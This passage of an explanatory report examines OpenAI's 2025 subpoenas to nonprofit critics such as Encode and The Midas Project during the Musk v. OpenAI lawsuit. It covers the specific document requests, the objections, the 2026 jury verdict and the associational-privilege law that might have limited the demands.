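These examples weaken complaints that Leading the Future spends heavily or that its nonprofit arm hides donors, but they do not excuse sending emails from an invented reporter. However, the posts against the chip bill, the anonymous accounts and Acutus all involved those who opposed AI regulation or its supporters. Model Republic could better answer charges of bias if it investigated Public First Action's undisclosed donors as persistently, especially since The Midas Project keeps most of its own donors' names private.

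## What OpenAI's subpoenas demanded and what became of them

OpenAI's legal basis for subpoenaing its critics was its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Only one of the seven nonprofits is known to have taken any part in that case, but either side in an American lawsuit can demand evidence from outsiders who may have it.

### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning the charity into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He first sued in March 2024 and refiled in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). His main claims were breach of charitable trust (that OpenAI had used his gifts for something other than their charitable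 purpose) and unjust enrichment (that the defendants had kept gains they had no right to).

In February 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI, he and other investors bid $97.375 billion to buy it. Law360 reported that OpenAI told the judge the offer showed the lawsuit to be "an improper bid to undermine a competitor", since Musk owns the rival xAI. Musk said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up its plan to become a for-profit business. The chair of OpenAI's board then said the company was not for sale.

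OpenAI countersued Musk and xAI on 9 April. OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a relentless campaign to harm it. The company listed attacks in the press and to his more than 200 million followers on X, a demand for corporate records, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its plans. It asked the court to make him stop and to hold him responsible for the damage.

The counterclaims also gave OpenAI's version of its early history. The company said that in 2017 Musk supported creating a for-profit business but wanted to be its chief executive, own most of the shares and control the board. His co-founders refused, and he left in February 2018. When OpenAI set up its capped-profit subsidiary a year later, he turned down an offer of equity and asked Altman to tell people that he had no financial interest in it. OpenAI could use this episode to argue that Musk knew about the business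 for years before he sued.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed in August 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The counterclaims mattered to OpenAI's other critics because they made Musk's treatment of the company a subject of the lawsuit. If he had secretly paid a nonprofit to attack OpenAI, the payment could have been evidence of harassment.

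### How a subpoena reaches an outsider

The parties to a federal lawsuit gather most of their evidence before trial, during discovery. They can send each other questions and requests for documents, but they need a subpoena to compel an outsider to provide evidence. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party's lawyer issue a subpoena with the court's authority before any judge has considered whether its demands are reasonable.

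Any adult who is not a party to the case can deliver a subpoena, and lawyers usually hire a professional process server. Many courts expect the server to hand the papers to the recipient in person, which can be difficult. Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*, reported that Musk's side tried 11 times to reach a woman who had been OpenAI's interim chief executive, evidently Mira Murati. A magistrate judge, who handles discovery disputes for the trial judge, then allowed delivery by FedEx.

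A recipient who does not want to hand over documents can object in writing, normally within 14 days. A timely objection suspends the duty to produce the documents. A recipient who ignores the subpoena risks being held in contempt of court. The usual grounds for objecting are that the documents are irrelevant, that finding them would be too much work, or that a legal privilege protects them. Associational privilege, which comes from the First Amendment, can protect a group from having to disclose its members, donors and internal communications.

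The lawyers can then negotiate a shorter list. If they cannot agree, the side that sent the subpoena must ask a judge to enforce it, which is often the first time a judge sees it. If the recipient is in another state, that judge may sit in a different court from the one hearing the lawsuit. The recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, but this costs more than writing an objection.

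According to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*, OpenAI subpoenaed Meta, the owner of Facebook, in June 2025 for documents about Musk's bid to take over OpenAI. Meta objected in July, and in August OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to comply.

A judge may well refuse. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the plaintiffs wanted internal documents from Microsoft, which was not a party. Magistrate Judge Illman (2025), in *Mag Judge Illman order re Microsoft discovery*, found that they had not shown a substantial need for such confidential commercial information. That standard concerns business secrets, so a judge would not necessarily apply it to a nonprofit's emails, but the ruling shows that outsiders have some protection when a party merely thinks their documents might be useful.

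American subpoenas are also much harder to enforce abroad. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who worked on the Not For Private Gain letter, lives in London. In a post reprinted by Mowshowitz, he joked that he had escaped a subpoena because OpenAI would have had to use the Hague Convention, an international treaty.

### Seven nonprofits and three individuals

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that by 20 October 2025 seven nonprofits had said publicly that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. OpenAI had also sent personal subpoenas to Nathan Calvin of Encode, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, bringing the total to at least ten.

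| Recipient | When | Connection to the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Encode, and Calvin personally | Early August 2025 | Amicus brief in Musk's case; Not For Private Gain; the August open letter |
| The Midas Project, and Johnston personally | 19 August | The OpenAI Files; the August open letter |
| Future of Life Institute | Tegmark in August, the institute on 2 October | A $10 million gift from Musk in 2015 |
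| San Francisco Foundation | By 20 October | The petition to California's attorney general |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | By 20 October | Not For Private Gain |
| Ekō | By 20 October | A public petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | By 20 October | Campaign for a California law against the conversion |

The Tech Oversight Project, which published the OpenAI Files with The Midas Project, had not reported receiving one.

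Encode was the only recipient known to have made a filing in Musk's case. In late December 2024 it submitted an amicus brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring. An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to the case, and filing one does not subject an organisation to a party's duties in discovery. According to Page, Encode's brief addressed a single legal question, whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, also filed an amicus brief.

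Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company subpoenaed Encode because of the brief. He said Encode was one of the first outsiders to support Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding. Page replied that OpenAI could find funding information in the brief. Both statements may be accurate, because funding disclosures in amicus briefs usually cover who paid for the brief, not everyone who funds the organisation.

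Page said that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Midas Project and Ekō had not filed amicus briefs. Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed these groups because several organisations had "joined in" after Musk sued and had campaigned against the restructuring, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". Johnston answered in October 2025 that his group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, according to Futurism. That dates its founding to March 2024, the month Musk first sued, which supports Kwon's point about the timing. But one of The Midas Project's first campaigns was against the coding startup Cognition, which makes it less likely that the group was created to help Musk against OpenAI.

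Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting months before the subpoena that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

### The nine requests to Encode

Kwon published the list of documents OpenAI wanted from Encode, saying people could judge for themselves what the subpoena was about. The table summarises the nine requests, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full.

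| | What OpenAI asked for | Who or what it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in forming Encode | Musk and his associates |
| 2 | Documents on any involvement in Encode's advocacy, lobbying or public statements about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute |
| 3 | Communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | The same four |
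| 4 | Documents on actual or possible gifts, grants, loans or investments | Musk and his companies |
| 5 | Documents showing all of Encode's funding, with each donor's name, amounts and dates | Every donor |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure, or any change to them | Anyone |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | Anyone |
| 8 | Documents on any involvement in the August open letter | Musk and his associates |
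| 9 | Documents on the February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI or its assets | Any bidder |

Requests 1, 4 and 8 were only about Musk and people or companies connected with him. OpenAI named two of his associates: Jared Birchall, who manages his wealth, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at his company Neuralink and a former OpenAI director. If Encode had no link to Musk, it could answer that it had no such documents. The open letter came out on 4 August and Calvin received the subpoenas early that month, so OpenAI's lawyers seem to have added the question about the letter at the last minute.

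Requests 2 and 3 also covered Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because of Musk's bid. Musk had approached Zuckerberg to help finance it, according to a court filing described in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made an offer, according to filings described by Fortune (2026). OpenAI still maintains on its website that there is evidence that the two men coordinated against it. None of this concerned Encode directly, but asking about Meta was at least connected to the counterclaims.

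Including the Future of Life Institute made both requests considerably wider. Calvin said that the documents OpenAI wanted on Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist. But the institute helps fund Encode, and both organisations criticised OpenAI, so they may well have written to each other about the company. OpenAI could therefore have obtained ordinary correspondence between the two allies, including correspondence that never mentioned Musk.

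Request 9 was also broader than it first appears, because OpenAI asked for all documents "concerning" any past or possible bid. That could include an email from one Encode employee to another sharing a news story about Musk's $97 billion offer. Encode, a small policy group, was unlikely to know much more about the offer than what was in the news.

The three remaining requests covered much more than Musk. OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" every source of Encode's funding. This common legal phrase means enough paperwork to establish the facts, so Encode could have complied with a single spreadsheet, but that spreadsheet would have revealed every donor, including employees of AI companies.

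Request 6, on OpenAI's governance, would have taken far more work to answer. Encode had helped write the Not For Private Gain letters, so the request covered drafts, strategy notes and messages to former OpenAI employees. The request did not mention Musk, and OpenAI did not need Encode's documents to understand its own governance. Complying would have shown OpenAI how its opponents were trying to persuade the two officials who could still block its plan.

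The most contentious request, number 7, concerned SB 53, the California AI safety bill that Encode had co-sponsored and that the legislature was still considering in August. OpenAI wanted all documents about the bill, "including" any about coordination with Musk, so the request was not limited to documents involving him. Calvin said the subpoenas called for his private messages to California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

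Kwon said that critics were reading too much into the word "all". Lawyers routinely ask for all documents, he wrote, and expect to agree on a narrower list after the recipient objects. Discovery often does work this way, but OpenAI's lawyers also chose the subject of the request, and they could have limited it to Musk's involvement in SB 53, as they did for the open letter.

### What OpenAI wanted from The Midas Project and others

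The 15-page subpoenas to The Midas Project and to Johnston were largely similar. OpenAI again asked about links to Musk and Meta and all funding sources, and for all documents about its own governance or structure. It added a request about investments in OpenAI by for-profit companies and did not mention SB 53. Kwon published this subpoena too, in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted, and pointed out the omission.

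Even without SB 53, the request about governance covered a large part of The Midas Project's work. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI whether Musk funded him, but that OpenAI had in practice asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Field reported that the OpenAI Files drew partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and that the group also held private information about people who had signed the open letter. Courts commonly issue protective orders that let only certain people read sensitive evidence, so OpenAI's executives might never have seen the names. But its lawyers would have, so a former employee who feared retaliation might not have been reassured.

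OpenAI asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills. One was SB 1047, the broader AI safety bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, almost a year before the request. The other, AB 501, might have barred OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company. The request about AB 501 had some connection to Musk's case, which also concerned the conversion, but SB 1047 was about the safety of AI models.

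Bell said OpenAI's subpoena to the San Francisco Foundation included a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, but OpenAI also asked for everything the foundation had on its structure and governance. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the subpoenas the institute received "quite broad", like those to Encode and others. OpenAI's lawyers evidently started from a common list and adapted it to each recipient's work.

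### The visits to Calvin's and Johnston's homes

A sheriff's deputy knocked on Calvin's door on a Tuesday night as he was sitting down to dinner with his wife. OpenAI served him with two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin thought OpenAI could reasonably have sent questions about Musk or Encode's funders to the organisation's corporate address, but he objected to a deputy coming to his home and to the demand for his private messages.

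Kwon gave OpenAI's account after asking its outside law firm. He said the firm had used its standard vendor and that deputies quite commonly work part-time as process servers. He had also heard that somebody phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, so the visit "should not have been a surprise".

The deputy's other job is a plausible explanation, and Calvin did not say that the sheriff's office was acting on its own authority. Delivery to someone's home is also normal when a subpoena names an individual. Calvin and Kwon disagree about whether Calvin was warned. Calvin described a surprise, while Kwon was passing on what others had told him, so a record of the call would be better evidence than either account. If there was a call, it could have left Calvin unsure what papers were coming or who would bring them.

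Johnston was travelling in California on 19 August when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was knocking on the door with legal documents. The man was OpenAI's process server, from a local firm called Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received both subpoenas by email.

### Objections, and what OpenAI obtained

Encode sent a written objection explaining why it would not hand over its private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had dealt with each other civilly and professionally. He said Calvin's lawyer told OpenAI in some cases that Encode had no such documents and in others refused to respond. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," Kwon wrote, adding that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

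By these accounts, OpenAI got little from Encode beyond a statement that it had no ties to Musk. OpenAI's and Encode's accounts of the correspondence are compatible if the lawyers spoke before Encode objected but not afterwards. OpenAI does not seem to have tried to negotiate the narrower list that Kwon described as the normal next step. It asked for a court order within about two months of subpoenaing Meta, but there is no sign that it sought one against Encode. Perhaps OpenAI thought the documents were not worth the effort, or its lawyers expected to lose.

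The Midas Project also withheld much of what OpenAI wanted. Johnston talked to a lawyer and to other recipients, and learned that legal professionals considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. Field reported that by October he had avoided handing over the full set of documents, which leaves open whether he handed over some.

Less is known about how the other five responded. The Future of Life Institute had little time to respond, since it received its subpoena on 2 October and Kwon announced less than two weeks later that discovery was closed.

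### What the subpoenas cost

The recipients still had to pay for legal advice or find it free. Encode, which then had three employees, found lawyers who charged nothing. Calvin told Field that this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. The Midas Project was even less able to afford a dispute, because Johnston said its tax return showed less than $75,000 in income for the previous year.

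James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said the recipients faced high costs whether they complied or resisted. Complying would mean searching their records extensively and writing detailed responses, while getting a judge to cancel a subpoena would mean paying for a court fight with OpenAI. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to cover their legal fees. A written objection costs less than complying or going to court, but a small group may not know it can object this way until it has spoken to a lawyer.

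After receiving the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy insurance for legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down. At least one said it was concerned about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field, describing this as another way of constraining speech. Without such insurance, a single libel suit could bankrupt a group that small.

It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI caused. Insurers might have been wary of The Midas Project anyway because of its work, and Johnston seems not to have approached them before August. But one insurer mentioned the dispute, which is direct evidence that the subpoenas, or the publicity about them, did some damage. Johnston helped create that publicity, although he could hardly have objected publicly to the subpoenas without doing so.

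The San Francisco Foundation can afford lawyers, so the subpoenas harmed it mainly by drawing attention away from the future of the nonprofit's assets. Bell complained that people ended up with a story about subpoenas instead of one about "what's really at stake here". The attorneys general approved the restructuring a week after Field's article appeared.

### Judge Hixson's order of August 2025

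Several of OpenAI's critics pointed out that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson had already criticised the company's conduct in discovery, in an order he issued in late August 2025, shortly after Johnston received his subpoenas.

The order settled a dispute over evidence about Musk's takeover bid. Musk's lawyers said that he and xAI had already given OpenAI their documents on the bid, and that OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, Malay Mail (2025) reported. OpenAI answered that its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years". It wanted to question Musk, the other bidders and a representative of xAI under oath because Musk's side had said they mostly discussed the bid orally and so had few documents.

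Hixson had earlier allowed OpenAI to look into the bid and Musk's past plans for the company. According to Field, Hixson then wrote that the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was seeking under that permission. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that Hixson blocked further discovery on the bid and ruled that questions about the offer and any involvement by Meta or Zuckerberg would have to wait.

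Hixson was therefore not ruling on whether Encode or The Midas Project had to answer their subpoenas. Calvin was careful about this, writing that a magistrate judge had chastised OpenAI "more broadly" for its behaviour in discovery. Mowshowitz told Kwon, without support from the order, that the judge had admonished OpenAI for how far it had gone beyond asking whether Encode was working with a competitor.

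The order did weaken OpenAI's position indirectly. Encode's subpoena included one request about the bid and two that covered Meta. If OpenAI could not yet get more evidence on these subjects from Musk and Meta, it would have struggled to persuade a judge that a three-person nonprofit should provide it. The order helped the recipients less on donors, governance and SB 53, although a judge who already thought OpenAI was asking for too much would probably not have been sympathetic to those requests either.

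OpenAI continued to subpoena critics after the order, since the Future of Life Institute received its subpoena about five weeks later.

### The trial and the verdict

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The judge had decided in March to hold a single trial and have the jury address whether Musk had filed each claim in time, according to *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also thought it unlikely that he could get punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the person who sued.

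The takeover bid, which Hixson had put off, came up after all on 30 April, when Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document while OpenAI's side was questioning Musk. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that the lawyers had inadvertently opened the door to wide-ranging and possibly damaging evidence about the bid.

After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its verdict, but she accepted it the same day, 18 May. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

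Musk had three years to sue, according to Fortune (2026). Counting back from his federal lawsuit puts the cut-off at August 2021. More than two years before that, OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary and, by its account, offered him a stake. Musk's complaint covered more than the subsidiary's existence, but this timing made it difficult to argue that he had only recently learned of OpenAI's commercial plans.

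The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, as Musk claimed and most of the subpoenaed groups believed. They also did not decide whether Musk had harassed OpenAI or made a sham bid, the allegations that gave the company its clearest reason to ask outsiders about him.

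Musk, who had lost on the question of timing, called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers suggested that his appeal might be difficult.

OpenAI has since written on its website that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. This fits Gonzalez Rogers's acceptance of the jury's finding, but readers could mistake it for news that Musk has lost his appeal.

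## Fact-finding or intimidation: the dispute over the subpoenas

Musk's defeat did not settle whether OpenAI had been right to subpoena its critics. The jury decided only that he had sued too late, and no public record shows any court ruling on the subpoenas to the seven nonprofits. The two sides have mostly argued about them in public, especially since 10 October 2025, when Calvin told his story in posts on X and Kwon replied the same day.

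### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a legitimate reason to ask outsiders about Musk. The judge had let it pursue its claims of a "years-long harassment campaign" (Reuters, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). OpenAI then had to prove those claims, and some of the evidence might be outside Musk's own files.

Some of OpenAI's critics were new, had not named all their donors and made arguments similar to Musk's. Kwon found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk and said this "raises legitimate questions about what is going on", according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI had already written in its May 2025 letter to Bonta that its most powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative" about it to advance their commercial interests.

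In at least one case, OpenAI asked politely for information before issuing a subpoena. POLITICO's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reports that in spring 2025 OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wrote to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, pointed out that the group's positions echoed Musk's, and requested a meeting and the names of its funders.

Kwon also defended the broad wording as a starting point for negotiation, and said a group with no relevant documents could say so. Broad requests have a legitimate use, since a question about payments from Musk could miss money that came through a friend or company OpenAI had never heard of. A subpoena is also not an accusation of wrongdoing. Encode refused to hand over its documents, and there is no sign that it faced a legal penalty.

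Kwon was less convincing about SB 53. He said OpenAI had not opposed the bill, only commented on harmonising it with other standards. But OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin told Goldman that this could have exempted OpenAI and other big developers from key requirements. Even if OpenAI saw the change as harmonisation, it was trying to change a bill while demanding documents from one of its sponsors.

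### The critics' case

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them all. According to Futurism, Johnston later told an interviewer that OpenAI had wanted to know which former employees his group had spoken to and what was said.

Michael Page, the former litigator and OpenAI employee, made the most careful legal argument, in posts that Mowshowitz reprinted. He agreed that OpenAI had a right to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrowly tailored and well founded, but he thought they were neither. As far as he could see, OpenAI's only basis for suspecting the groups was that they thought its conversion was against the public interest.

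Many people with no tie to Musk thought the same. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, said most people who work on AI safety were sceptical of the conversion. Like Encode, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge for permission to weigh in on Musk's case, according to Fortune. OpenAI quoted a proposed brief from former employees in its letter to Bonta, because they had described its 2019 structure as an important safeguard.

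The critics also found the timing suspicious. Encode received its subpoena while California's legislature was debating SB 53, and The Midas Project received one while the attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring. Johnston suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to "bury us in paperwork" during the critical weeks. The timing is weak evidence of intimidation, because OpenAI was gathering evidence that summer for a trial the following spring, which could explain why the subpoenas arrived in August. But OpenAI asked about SB 53 in one of the subpoenas, which the trial schedule does not explain.

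Why OpenAI needed personal subpoenas is a more serious question than the visits to Calvin's and Johnston's homes. A personal subpoena does not necessarily duplicate one sent to an employer, because it can cover messages on someone's own phone that the employer does not hold. But it also makes an employee personally responsible for answering a very large company. Encode's vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told Goldman it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you".

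OpenAI's conduct weakens its moral argument for transparency about funding. Futurism reported that OpenAI founded, funded and directed a child-safety coalition without making this clear to groups that endorsed it. At least two of them withdrew their support when they found out. This makes it harder for OpenAI to present hidden funding as a sign of bad faith, though it doesn't affect what the company could legally demand in Musk's case.

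### Criticism from current and former OpenAI staff

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas on the day Calvin described them. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public and engage productively on SB 53. He worried that the company was becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

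Achiam compared the episode with OpenAI's exit agreements, which had threatened departing employees' equity. In his view, OpenAI had learned from that scandal that it could lose the public's trust by even seeming to target "the little guy". He did not accuse anyone of setting out to intimidate Encode. He thought misuse of power usually came from many small, borderline choices that nobody challenged.

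OpenAI disbanded his seven-person team in early 2026 and made him its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. No public evidence links this to his posts.

Former insiders were mostly critical too. Steven Adler suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew the company was doing this. Helen Toner, the former director, praised some of OpenAI's safety research but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". But when the journalist Timothy Lee described the subpoenas as "scorched-earth legal tactics", Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called this extremely hyperbolic. Lee answered that he had covered similar cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving this way.

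Several of these people had already taken sides. Toner had voted to fire Altman and signed the August open letter, and Page had worked on Not For Private Gain with some of the subpoenaed groups. Achiam's criticism carries more weight because he still worked for OpenAI and praised the company in the same posts. But he was responding to Calvin's account on the day it appeared, and he did not say he knew how OpenAI's lawyers had chosen the requests.

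### Was Musk behind any of the groups?

There is no public evidence that Musk paid any of the seven groups to attack OpenAI, but the company had better reasons to ask some than others about this.

| Group | Reason for suspicion | Evidence against a link |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 | It has much larger donors and has graded his company xAI poorly |
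| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | New, with largely unknown donors | It denies that Musk funds it and has named two other funders |
| Encode | It supported Musk in court and gets money from the Future of Life Institute | It says it has never spoken to him or taken his money |
| The Midas Project | It began in the month Musk first sued | It says the same, and has criticised xAI |
| Ekō | Its petition against the restructuring | It has campaigned against Musk |
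| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Its work on Not For Private Gain | It has publicly criticised Musk, according to Page |
| San Francisco Foundation | Its petition to Bonta | It told OpenAI before the subpoena that it had no relationship with him |

The Future of Life Institute has the clearest connection to Musk. Besides making the 2015 gift, he signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Reuters reported at the time that the EU's lobbying register listed the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder. That entry cannot have included Vitalik Buterin's far larger gift in 2021, after which the institute had little need for Musk's money. The institute's outside panel gave Musk's company xAI a D in July 2025, a full grade below OpenAI. Musk's ties to the institute gave OpenAI good reason to ask it about him, but his past gifts do not show that he had any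 part in its criticism of OpenAI.

The institute also helps fund Encode, so OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether Musk's money had reached Encode indirectly. Encode's denial that Musk funds it does not quite rule this out, because a grantmaker's money comes from many donors. But a gift Musk made to the institute ten years earlier would be poor evidence of a secret campaign in 2025.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was the most opaque of the seven. It had incorporated so recently that it had not yet filed tax documents describing its funding. It called itself a grassroots organisation, but it had a prominent law firm and had sponsored a bill that could have stopped OpenAI's conversion. Its spokesperson, Becky Warren, told POLITICO that Musk did not fund it. She said its funders included Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer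 and whistleblower who had died the previous year. The family had publicly asked Musk to look into Balaji's death, but that does not suggest he funded the coalition.

Part of OpenAI's evidence against the coalition was that its head, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. OpenAI suspected a connection with Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The elderly couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street's former name, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also called Gardner a "prop" whose role was to hide the identity of a real opponent, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

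After trying to subpoena the coalition, OpenAI complained to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's lobbying rules. It alleged that the coalition had broken those rules and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The complaint does not prove either charge, and there is no sign of a public finding against the coalition. But Warren named only some of its funders, so outsiders cannot rule out a link to Musk.

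Ekō was an especially unlikely front for Musk. In February 2025, TechCrunch reported on an Ekō investigation in which Musk's platform, X, approved test ads containing hate speech shortly before Germany's election. A secret funder might tolerate some criticism as cover, but he would have little reason to pay for investigations of his own company.

The trial does not seem to have produced evidence of payments to any of the groups. That is only weak evidence in the groups' favour, because the jury never decided OpenAI's harassment claims, and OpenAI may have had little reason to present evidence of payments.

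On 6 April 2026, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). He accused Musk and Zuckerberg of working together against OpenAI (Russell, *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*). None of the press accounts mentions an accusation against the subpoenaed nonprofits. If OpenAI had found that Musk was funding one of them, this letter would have been another obvious place to say so.

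The letter did rely on better evidence that Musk worked through other people. Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating ‘Attacks’* quotes a New Yorker report that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of them paid by him, had circulated dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. This makes OpenAI's general suspicion of hidden proxies more reasonable. But the intermediaries were spreading personal allegations about Altman, which is very different from asking an attorney general to protect a charity's assets.

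### What a judge would probably have allowed

A judge deciding whether to enforce the subpoenas would first have asked whether the documents were "relevant to any party's claim or defense" and proportionate to the needs of the case, as the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require. The judge would have considered, among other things, how important the evidence was, what resources each side had and whether someone else could provide it more easily.

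People and groups outside a lawsuit get additional protection. Lawyers who issue a subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on the recipient, and a judge can penalise them if they do not. A judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material, as a 2026 ruling on FindLaw explains. Recipients often argue that the parties to the lawsuit could supply the same information. Musk's advisers made this argument in 2024 when people suing over his takeover of Twitter subpoenaed them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware.

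Associational privilege can protect documents even if they are relevant. It goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the state could not force it to reveal its ordinary members, because fear of reprisals would keep people from joining. A private company's subpoena can raise the same problem, because a court, which is part of the state, has to order the disclosure.

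For federal courts in California, the closest precedent is *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Same-sex couples were challenging California's ban on same-sex marriage and wanted internal messages from the campaign that had promoted it. The Ninth Circuit refused and set out how the privilege works in civil lawsuits:

1. The group must show that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, for example by exposing them to harassment.
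2. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored, and that it cannot get the information elsewhere.

The privilege in *Perry* protected private messages about strategy among a campaign's core members, but not everything they had sent to outsiders. The trial court later ordered groups on the other side of the marriage campaign to hand over some of their documents, even though they were not parties to the case. Encode or The Midas Project might therefore have had to hand over some messages they had sent to journalists or allies, if they were relevant to Musk's case.

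*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) is more directly about donors. California required charities to disclose their major donors to the attorney general, and two conservative charities objected. The Supreme Court struck down the rule 6–3 because the state was collecting far more names than it needed to investigate fraud. It held that such demands must be narrowly tailored, even if they serve an important purpose. Rob Bonta, the attorney general named in the case, later reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. The case was about a blanket government rule, so it would not automatically have decided a dispute over one subpoena, but it strengthened the recipients' argument for keeping their donors private.

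These principles apply differently to different parts of Encode's subpoena. The request about gifts from Musk was probably enforceable. Such a gift could have helped prove harassment, OpenAI named a particular donor, and Encode could have answered in a sentence. Even Mowshowitz, who condemned the subpoena as a whole, did not fault OpenAI for this request. Encode could have told OpenAI to ask Musk first, but a judge might reasonably have let OpenAI check his answer.

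OpenAI would have had much more trouble getting the names of all Encode's funders. Its best argument was that Musk might have used an intermediary Encode didn't recognize. But OpenAI had separately asked about gifts he had made "directly or indirectly", and most donors could not be relevant to whether he had harassed the company. OpenAI also wanted to know whether investors in its other rivals funded Encode, but its harassment claims were against Musk and xAI.

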